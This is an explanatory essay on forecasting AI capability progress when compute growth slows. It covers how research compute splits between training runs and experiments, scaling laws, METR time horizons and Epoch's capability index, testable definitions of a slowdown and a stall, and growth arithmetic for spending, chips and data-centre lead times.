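# Forecasting the pace of AI research when compute gets costlier, and telling a slowdown from a stall

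## How compute and money turn into AI progress

Most forecasts of how capable AI systems will become start from compute, the computing power that developers use to build and run those systems. Researchers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o took roughly 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Since about 2010, developers have increased the compute behind their largest models several-fold a year and paid more for each generation, and the models have kept improving. Budgets cannot keep growing this fast forever. To predict what happens when their growth slows, forecasters need to know how much of the improvement came from increasing compute.

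Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that forecasts of AI progress should start from compute. It argues that new algorithms and better data matter mainly because they let developers use more compute. Epoch AI calls whether this is true a key uncertainty, since capabilities could improve faster than a compute-based forecast implies if compute is not the bottleneck.

### Training, experiments and serving

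An AI company divides its compute among final training runs, experiments, and serving. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Experiments are trial runs at various scales, the generation of synthetic training data, and the training of models that the company never releases. Serving, also called inference, means running finished models for customers. Research compute is the sum of final training compute (C) and experiment compute (E).

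Final training runs get most of the public attention but account for a small part of compute spending. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 bill at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, a cost the company was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed a spread of two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion, and added it to training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two. Of the resulting $5 billion, about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The remaining $4.5 billion or so went to experiments, broadly defined, and made up about two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending that year.

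The estimate is rough. The spending figures come from investor documents of September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips by 90 to 165 days and by $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is under a quarter of the $5 billion, so the conclusion that experiments dominate does not depend on the exact inputs.

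Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) compared them with OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI, although OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times as large as either of the others. Experiments probably make up a somewhat smaller share of the FLOP that companies perform than of their spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments due to failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs.

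Anyone who tracks only final training runs can misjudge whether research compute is rising or falling. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*), but OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The share of compute that goes to research also changes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at roughly half research and half inference, with more going to research the year before. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports, from the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's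 own use of its Claude models. Anthropic does not publish the split. It runs its chips as one shared pool and customers want more compute than it can supply, so using more chips to serve them leaves fewer for research.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a regularity that researchers fit to past training runs: as compute grows, a model's error falls along a smooth and predictable curve. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. In its simplest form the law is

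L = L₀ + k · C^(−a)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, L₀ is a floor that more compute does not remove, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from the data. The exponent a is small. Take a = 0.05 for illustration. Ten times the compute then multiplies the avoidable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Suppose the price of a FLOP stays fixed and the first model costs $10 million to train:

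| Training cost | Extra cost of this step | Avoidable loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | – | 100% |
| $100 million | $90 million | 89% |
| $1 billion | $900 million | 79% |
| $10 billion | $9 billion | 71% |

The four rows are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so progress looks steady. But each step costs ten times as much as the one before. At this exponent, a developer would need about a million times as much compute (2^20) to halve the avoidable loss. Cheaper chips lower the bill, but each step still takes ten times as much compute as the last.

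CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave an early example with real tasks. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. Extrapolation puts the share at about 80% for $1 billion and only 90% for $1 trillion. Each additional percentage point therefore costs $9 million on the first step, $180 million on the second and about $100 billion on the last.

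Record pass rates had already exceeded those projections when CSET published them, because users had found better ways of applying existing models. A scaling law of this kind describes the effect of more compute when methods stay the same, but methods keep improving. CSET saw initial signs that diminishing returns were dampening the drive for larger models, but it also allowed that a small gain in performance might make possible something valuable enough to justify the cost. Budgets have continued to rise since then.

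### Software efficiency and effective compute

Better methods let developers get the same capability from less training compute. Software efficiency (A) measures how much capability a unit of training compute yields, relative to some starting date, and forecasters call its growth algorithmic progress. Multiplying it by training compute gives effective compute, A × C: the amount of compute that the old methods would have needed for the same result. For two models a year apart:

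- First model: C = 1 × 10^26 FLOP and A = 1, so effective compute is 1 × 10^26.
- Second model: C = 2 × 10^26 FLOP and A = 3.5, so effective compute is 7 × 10^26.

The second developer pays for twice as many operations and gets the benefit of seven times as many. The estimate of 3.5 times a year comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). A is not observed directly, so Whitfill and colleagues infer it partly using their own model of progress, though the result agrees with a separate 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. Treating software efficiency as a single multiplier is also a simplification, since a new method may help large models more than small ones.

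Developers make software more efficient largely by testing new methods in experiments, which use compute. A tighter research budget can therefore slow progress both by limiting the size of the next training run and by limiting the experiments that would have made later runs more efficient. Forecasters disagree most about how strong the second effect is and how far good researchers can make up for missing compute.

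### Existing capabilities get cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

The price of an AI capability that already exists falls fast. If software efficiency grows 3.5-fold in a year, a result that took 10^26 FLOP needs about 2.9 × 10^25 the year after. Any saving on hardware would lower the price further. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Competitors save too, because a company that learns from the leaders which ideas work can skip much of the exploration. Denain and Wu point out that such a company might repeat a result for a fraction of the original cost.

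By contrast, the cost of the next frontier step, meaning a model more capable than any before it, has risen. OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to leaked financial documents reported in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. These figures include research costs other than compute. Anthropic's compute spending, including the cost of serving its models, nearly quadrupled from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to filing figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

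If the trend continues to 2030, Epoch AI expects the hardware for the largest training runs to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The amortised cost of developing a single model would be in the billions, because the same machines later do other work. Headline writers tend to confuse the two figures.

Gains in software efficiency contribute to both trends. A developer that can reach last year's level with less than a third of the compute rarely cuts its spending. It spends the whole budget, and usually a larger one, on building more capable models. Falling prices are therefore weak evidence that frontier progress has become affordable. Prices could keep falling for some time after frontier progress had slowed, as other companies caught up and engineers made existing models cheaper to run.

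### Two yardsticks of capability

Loss is a poor guide to the useful work a model can do, so forecasters need a more direct measure. One is the time horizon (Y), which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced in 2025. METR establishes how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, which range from seconds to many hours, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of each agent's success rate against task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the agent itself runs. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, is always shorter.

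In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the most capable models are reaching the limit of what those tasks can measure.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether the time horizon follows its own scaling law, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same training methods. If horizon is a power of effective compute, the logarithm of horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family, with the same slope in both. Once each combination of family and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, and about 95% after a correction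 for how well each model balanced its size against its training data. The line held over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. Whitfill and colleagues do not call this decisive, because it covers only two families and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

The other yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), draws on a wider range of tests. Any single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near 100%. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how the index gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks, linked through models that have taken several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has one capability score and each benchmark has a difficulty (D) and a slope (s), and Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates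 them by

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(ECI − D)))

A model whose ECI equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI observed that, when the index came out, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra amount to a little over three doublings.

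The index is imperfect because developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks, and scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data and refits the whole set. But it is well suited to forecasting because Epoch AI fits it using only benchmark results, without information on compute or release dates. A link between compute and ECI therefore cannot be an artefact of how the index is constructed.

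### From a budget to a forecast

A forecast has to estimate how much compute a budget buys, how much research that compute supports, and how much capability the research produces. The first step is simple in principle. With the chip that Denain and Wu take as standard, at $2 an hour and a quarter of its peak speed, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP. If a company spends $1 billion on compute, gives half to research and puts a tenth of that half into a final training run, the run costs $50 million and uses about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Across the range of prices and utilisation rates that Denain and Wu consider plausible for ordinary training, the same $50 million could buy between 0.9 × 10^25 and 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of levels, because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out.

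The effect of research on capability is harder to predict. Training compute raises effective compute immediately, while experiment compute raises it through software efficiency, after a delay and with returns that may diminish as the easier improvements run out. For a decade, budgets, chips and software efficiency all rose together, so a forecaster could do well by extending the trend line without knowing how much each contributed. Once budgets grow more slowly, the forecast depends on how much each contributes.

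## Defining a slowdown and a stall so that a forecast can be checked

A forecast that AI progress will slow can be checked only if it states what will slow, compared with which earlier rate, and for how long. Otherwise, two people can look at the same models and disagree about whether progress slowed.

### Why "slowing" is ambiguous

METR's original study in 2025 found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites more recent METR readings of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or roughly one every three months. If the horizon now started doubling every six months, progress would be slightly faster than the trend since 2019 but half as fast as in the past two years.

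The choice of measure matters just as much. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, lists the doubling times that METR estimated for several kinds of task. Task length doubled every 2.5 months for PhD-level science questions, every seven months for software and every 20 months for autonomous driving. At those rates, a year brings nearly five doublings for science questions and just over half a doubling for driving.

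Even on a single measure, equal steps may not be equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours look the same on METR's chart, because both are tenfold rises. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether they are the same by reanalysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. One of their models takes the form

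log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance that a system completes a task that takes a person time t, α is the system's ability, β is a constant and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, and their curves predicted held-out results better. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so the step from 3 to 30 minutes was much the easier of the two.

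If models improved at a constant pace in terms of difficulty, their time horizons would rise quickly across the flat stretch and then more slowly, which could look like a slowdown. Frontier models crossed that stretch sometime between March 2024 and August 2025, so the three-month doubling time may partly reflect it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and they consider the ECI harder to interpret because it is not tied to human time.

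Duration matters because progress comes in steps, with each new model. If a developer releases a model in January that is a full year's progress ahead of the last one, and nothing better appears until December, the frontier will not have advanced for eleven months, even though progress is still on trend.

### Four shapes of slower progress

Forecasters who expect progress to slow may have very different paths in mind. To compare these paths, let g be the rate of progress before the change, in doublings of the time horizon per year, and let t be the number of years since the change began.

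- **Slower exponential.** The rate drops to a fixed fraction s of its old value and stays there. The gain after t years is s · g · t doublings.
- **Growth that decays as 1/t.** The rate is g / (1 + t/τ), where τ is a constant in years, and the gain is g · τ · ln(1 + t/τ). Each doubling takes longer than the last, but there is no ceiling. Some models predict this path when compute stays constant.
- **S-curve.** The horizon approaches a ceiling H, following h(t) = H / (1 + (H/h₀ − 1) · e^(−kt)), where h₀ is the starting horizon and k sets the early growth rate.
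- **Sudden stop.** Progress follows the old trend until time T and then ends. The gain is g · t before T and g · T after it.

A reasonable value for g is three doublings a year, or one every four months, which lies between the two METR trends. The ECI rose at a similar rate over the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, gaining about 15 points a year, or roughly three doublings. The table below uses g = 3, s = 2/3, τ = 2 years, a ceiling at 16 times the starting horizon (with k = g · ln 2) and a stop after nine months. It shows doublings gained, with the multiple of the starting horizon in brackets.

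| Shape | Gain after t years | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 3t | 3.0 (8×) | 9.0 (512×) | 15.0 (about 33,000×) |
| Slower exponential | 2t | 2.0 (4×) | 6.0 (64×) | 10.0 (1,024×) |
| 1/t decay | 6 · ln(1 + t/2) | 2.4 (5×) | 5.5 (45×) | 7.5 (183×) |
| S-curve | log₂(16 / (1 + 15 · 2^(−3t))) | 2.5 (6×) | 4.0 (16×) | 4.0 (16×) |
| Sudden stop | 3t up to t = 0.75, then 2.25 | 2.3 (5×) | 2.3 (5×) | 2.3 (5×) |

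After one year, the four shapes are within half a doubling of each other, or about 2.5 ECI points, which is little more than the 2 points between the two best models in September 2026. The current rate of progress barely helps to tell them apart, because at month 12 the slower exponential, the 1/t curve and the S-curve are all rising at about two doublings a year. Only the sudden stop stands out, and observers at the time could mistake it for a gap between releases.

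If the horizon starts at 16 hours, by year five the slower exponential reaches tasks that would take a person about eight working years, while the sudden stop leaves models at tasks of under two working weeks. These curves are exact, and telling them apart would take longer with noisy data.

Past data have not settled the shape of the trend either. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They put the curve's midpoint, after which the horizon grows by fewer minutes each month, at 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve because it has an extra parameter and they fitted it to the horizon in minutes, whereas METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of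 the horizon. Ge and colleagues accept that the two fits are not directly comparable and that data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

That fit can now be checked against later models. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5 scored 137 minutes two months after the estimated midpoint, so the fit implied a ceiling below about five hours. By February 2026, METR's measurement was 12 hours. METR had enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in the meantime, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but for the fit to hold, that change would have to account for a more than twofold difference.

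This does not rule out S-curves in general, since a new fit could place the ceiling higher. Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which basic capability and reasoning follow separate S-curves that are multiplied together, with the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. They present neither fit as a rigorous forecast. Anyone forecasting an S-curve needs to name the ceiling in advance, because otherwise it can be raised after each new record.

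### How official scenarios draw the line

Hobbs and colleagues explicitly distinguish a scenario in which "progress stalls" from one in which "progress slows", alongside scenarios in which it continues or accelerates. They used evidence up to October 2025 and gave the scenarios no probabilities. The experts they interviewed mostly expected something between slowing and continuing, but considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Their study is a working paper and does not represent the OECD's official view.

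In the stall scenario, existing methods hit fundamental limits soon after 2025, and no innovation on the scale of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, replaces them. The best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They do short, clearly scoped tasks, still make things up, and need detailed prompting and review. In the slowdown scenario, deep learning matures and researchers have already found most of the easy improvements. Systems in 2030 can do well-scoped work that takes people hours or days and can be useful assistants on a computer, but they remain weak at learning new skills after release.

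The causes overlap a good deal. Falling investment, public caution or government policy could lead to either scenario, according to Hobbs and colleagues, so knowing the cause would not tell an observer which one was under way. Their annex separates the two more sharply:

- **Stall:** the time horizon levels off at double its 2025 value. For software this is about 4 hours.
- **Slowdown:** each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. For software this leads to about 2 days by mid-2030, against 24 days if the old trend continued.

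The annex counts a day as 24 hours of human work, so those lengths are longer than they look. Its month is 43,830 minutes, or just over 30 such days. Two days therefore means 48 hours of work, or six eight-hour working days.

The slowdown rule is a version of 1/t decay. If the first software doubling takes seven months, the next four take 9.1, 11.8, 15.4 and 20 months. By mid-2030 the fifth doubling is under way, and progress is about a third as fast as it was at the start. In the formula above, this gives τ = 7/0.3, or about 23 months, almost the same as the two years in the table.

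Applying the same rule to every kind of task gives some odd results. In the slowdown scenario, the length of mathematics problems that AI can solve rises 200-fold, from about two hours to 17 days. This counts as slow only because the length had been doubling every 2.9 months. Hobbs and colleagues describe their projections as illustrative.

The five British scenarios, which the Government Office for Science published in June 2026, also without likelihoods, contain no stall. AI is least capable in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", and in both, progress slows only after 2028. The causes in Slow Burn are limited compute, current model designs and a shortage of good data for specialised work, while in Open Frontier a conflict disrupts chip supply. Even so, by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. Even the lowest score on the capability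 scale describes systems "substantially more capable than those available today".

So the weakest British case is close to the OECD paper's slowdown, not its stall. This may be partly because the British team wrote after METR had reported its 12-hour figure. The agreement between the two on what a slowdown looks like is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also reviewed or advised on the British scenarios as an outside expert.

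### Checking the stall scenario

The stall scenario has already failed in its original form. In that scenario the software horizon levelled off at about 4 hours, but METR's measurement was 12 hours by the month of publication and at least 16 by May 2026. Even the "progress continues" path, which starts from GPT-5's 137 minutes and doubles every seven months, would not have reached 12 hours before the end of 2026. The change in METR's tasks may explain some of the difference, but not enough to be consistent with a plateau.

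Hobbs and colleagues describe a variant in which general progress largely stalls while AI agents keep improving in fields with plenty of training data, such as software. METR's time horizon alone cannot rule out this variant, because its tasks are mostly software. The ECI is better evidence against it, since it draws on a wider range of tests and has also kept rising. Neither measure provides much evidence about robots or other physical skills, where a plateau could go unnoticed.

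The stall predicted for 2025 did not happen, but that does not make a later one less likely. Hobbs and colleagues allow that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. AI has passed the 4-hour ceiling, but a forecaster could still defend the same scenario with a later date and a higher ceiling.

### Working definitions

From here on, "slowdown" and "stall" have the meanings in the table below. The main measure is the ECI of the best model available at each date. The time horizon is a cross-check where METR's tasks are long enough to measure it. The reference rate is 15 ECI points a year, or three doublings of the time horizon a year.

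| | Average rate, as a share of the reference rate | Period | ECI gain over the period | Doublings over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 10% to 75% | 12 months | 1.5 to 11.25 points | 0.3 to 2.25 |
| Stall | Below 10% | 18 months | Below 2.25 points | Below 0.45 |

With these definitions, a forecast can be proved wrong. If it predicts that the best ECI score will rise by less than 11.25 points during 2027, anyone can check it in January 2028. A rate above 75% of the reference counts as no clear change. A rate that has been below 10% of the reference for 12 months but not yet for 18 remains unclassified.

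The reference rate has to stay fixed. If forecasters updated it every year to match recent results, a gradual decline might never count as a slowdown, because each year would look much like the one before. The forecast also has to state the rate. The slower exponential in the earlier table runs at two doublings a year. That is a slowdown against a reference of three doublings a year, but a speed-up against the seven-month doubling time (about 1.7 doublings a year).

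With perfect data, the definitions classify the four shapes as follows. The slower exponential counts as a slowdown by the end of its first year. The 1/t curve and the S-curve both gain slightly too much in year one to qualify, but do so within another three months. The sudden stop first counts as a slowdown, because the 12-month average still includes some earlier growth, and becomes a stall shortly after the end of year two. The S-curve becomes a stall early in its fourth year. The 1/t curve remains a slowdown for about 18 years, because its rate takes that long to fall below a tenth of the old rate.

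These cut-offs are choices, since nothing special happens to AI research at 10% or 75% of its former pace. The upper limit allows for ordinary variation in release dates. The lower one is above zero because small gains and index revisions would keep the measured rate from ever being exactly zero. Eighteen months is longer than most gaps between releases, but waiting that long delays the classification. Moving a limit can change the result considerably. If a stall began at 25% of the reference rate instead of 10%, the 1/t curve would reach it after six years instead of 18.

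### A stall in inputs and a stall in capabilities

Both definitions apply to capabilities. Inputs, above all research compute, can stall separately. In an input stall, research compute has almost stopped growing, but a company with a constant supply can still train models and run experiments every day, and gains in software efficiency would still raise its effective compute. Those gains might slow without more compute, but capabilities would not stop improving as soon as compute stopped growing.

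Hobbs and colleagues point out that technical limits could also halt progress while investment remained high. Their stall scenario covers both this case and a collapse in investment, but the two would look different in the data. If methods had hit a limit, research compute would keep climbing while the ECI stayed flat. If money had run short, compute would level off first and the ECI might keep rising for some time.

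AI use can keep growing during either kind of stall. In the stall scenario, businesses continue to adopt AI and build products around it, and the Government Office for Science likewise expects further gains from better integration even if progress slows sharply. Rising revenue or user numbers therefore cannot show that frontier models are still improving.

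## How fast research compute can grow on a limited budget

An AI company's research compute grows if the company spends more on compute, if each dollar buys more of it, or if a larger share goes to research. These effects multiply:

growth of research compute = growth of spending × growth of performance per dollar × change in the research share

Each term is a multiple over one year, so a value of 1 means no change. If spending doubles, each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, and the research share stays the same, research compute triples. The equation is true by definition, so a forecast based on it can be wrong only if the rates used in it are wrong.

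### Current rates

Higher spending contributes most to compute growth. Compute spending was growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* in November 2026. Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. The 49% is an average over the chips that customers bought. Epoch AI notes that some chips offer better value, but most of the money goes to Nvidia, which earns high margins. Older estimates over longer periods put the growth at 30% to 35% a year.

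The research share can rise or fall. OpenAI's compute bill was about $6.8 billion in 2024, with research counted at its full cost. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the 2025 bill at about $16 billion. Research took about 74% of the bill in 2024 and 56% in 2025. In the identity, the bill grew by a factor of 2.35, compute per dollar by 1.49, and the research share changed by a factor of 0.77, so OpenAI's research compute grew about 2.7-fold. With a constant share, it would have grown 3.5-fold.

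Anthropic's share moved in the opposite direction. The prospectus figures in Tom's Hardware imply that training, research and internal use took at least 52% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. Total spending rose 3.8-fold, so research compute grew roughly 7-fold (3.84 × 1.49 × 1.29). Anthropic can't keep increasing its research share at this rate for long, because even if it stopped serving customers, the share could rise only another 1.5-fold.

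The same arithmetic works for the whole industry. Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, has grown about 70% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold since 2024.

### When spending grows half as fast

If spending triples each year, growing "half as fast" could mean that it doubles each year (a rise of 100% instead of 200%). It could also mean that spending takes twice as long to double, which gives 1.73-fold growth a year (the square root of 3). The table uses the second meaning and holds the research share constant.

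| Case | Spending | Performance per dollar | Research compute per year | Over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend | 3× | 1.49× | 4.5× | 400× |
| OpenAI's trend, halved | 1.73× | 1.49× | 2.6× | 44× |
| Anthropic's trend | 4× | 1.49× | 6.0× | 1,260× |
| Anthropic's trend, halved | 2× | 1.49× | 3.0× | 79× |
| Flat spending | 1× | 1.49× | 1.5× | 5× |

Because chips keep improving, halving the growth of spending cuts the growth of compute by less than half. On OpenAI's trend, the doubling time of research compute would lengthen from 5.6 months to 8.8 months, rather than the 11 months that halving compute growth would give. After four years, research compute would have grown 44-fold, leaving the company with about a ninth of what it would have had on the old trend. If performance per dollar grows only 1.35-fold a year, the four-year increase would be 30-fold.

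The hardware term is less reliable when chips are scarce, because it is based on chip purchase prices and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. The hourly rental price of an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026. If a company had to pay 30% more for all its compute, its hardware gain for the year would shrink from 1.49-fold to 1.15-fold. Anthropic secured $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multiyear ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Some of the recent growth in spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more compute.

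### Growth that cannot last

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. At Epoch AI's latest rates, larger budgets and better chips can account for nearly all of this growth, since training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and compute per dollar rises 1.49-fold, which together give 5.2-fold growth. But budgets for individual runs grew partly because developers drew on limited sources.

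A developer can also raise training compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI examined 38 frontier language models and found that training time had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It credits longer runs with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs can't usefully keep getting longer, because a long run commits a developer to the methods and chips available at the start, and a competitor that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Assuming that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months, with a 90% interval of 6 to 14 months. If the trend in training time continues, developers would reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

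If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months, so developers may already have stopped lengthening them. A longer final run takes chip time away from experiments, so it does not increase research compute as a whole.

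The share of research compute that goes to final training runs also has a ceiling. At OpenAI, that share was about a tenth in 2024. If research compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as in the halved case, but the compute for final runs keeps growing 5-fold, their share nearly doubles each year and passes half after about two and a half years. A company could hide a slowdown in its research compute this way for a while, but a smaller share would be left for experiments.

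Another temporary source of growth is reasoning training's catch-up with pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Reasoning training has a model practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. It started small, so developers could scale it up very fast. By some accounts in *AI in 2030*, training after the pretraining stage could soon use as much compute as pretraining itself. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reasoning training grows from 0.1 units to 1. Reasoning compute rises 10-fold, but total training compute rises only from 1.1 units to 2, or 1.8-fold. After that, reasoning training can grow only as fast as the overall budget allows, unless developers cut back on pretraining.

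The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about 4-fold a year and the world's about 3-fold. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. Sustaining 4-fold growth would require capital spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year (4 / 1.49) from a base that Epoch AI puts at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Spending would exceed $7 trillion by 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

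The industry's own growth also had a temporary source. Before ChatGPT, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips fairly easily. This untapped capacity, which Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes as an overhang, helped the world's AI computing capacity grow 1,000-fold from the start of 2022. Once chipmakers have switched the production lines they can spare, further growth depends on new factories.

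### Longer lead times

New factories and data centres take years to build, and larger projects take longer. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that this will slow the growth of compute well before money runs out.

They start from investors' uncertainty. A company that scaled up its compute 1,000-fold in one go would pay at least 1,000 times as much without knowing what it would earn. Edelman and Ho expect investors to proceed in steps of about 10-fold instead. At each step, they build the capacity, release products and look at the returns before deciding on the next. The larger the step, the longer each of these rounds takes:

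| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

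Lead time grows by roughly a year for every 10-fold increase in investment. Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth over $15 billion, was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, they put the date at around 2035.

A rough calculation reproduces the five-year delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 5.3 steps of 2.2-fold, or 5.3 years at one year each. The increase also spans 1.8 factors of ten, so lead time is 1.8 years longer at the end than at the start, and 0.9 years longer on average. If every step takes that much longer, the total is 5.3 × 1.9, or about ten years, which is roughly five years more than with constant lead time.

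Edelman and Ho raise several doubts about their own forecast. Better benchmarks might let investors predict returns without waiting for a release. Companies can seek permits before they have the money. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size usually takes one to two years. A government crash programme or robots could shorten lead times further. Edelman and Ho also allow that lead times might grow by only four months per 10-fold increase, which moves the trillion-dollar date in the calculation above to about 2032. Even if their forecast is correct, the effect would not immediately show up in training runs, because they expected that companies could keep scaling those 5-fold a year for another one or two years by giving them a larger share of compute.

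The argument depends most on whether investors wait for returns before funding more capacity. If a company orders the next batch of capacity before the last one is running, longer lead times delay deliveries only once, by 1.8 years in the example, and the date is about 2032 rather than 2035. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that it had about $895 billion of spending commitments at the end of September 2026, nearly all for compute. Some of them run until 2045. A company that waited for returns at each step would not have signed contracts on this scale.

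### The case that the trends last until 2030

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI is more optimistic and expects training compute to keep growing 4- to 5-fold a year until 2030, as it has since 2010. The largest models would then use about 10^29 FLOP, 1,000 times as much as the largest of 2025.

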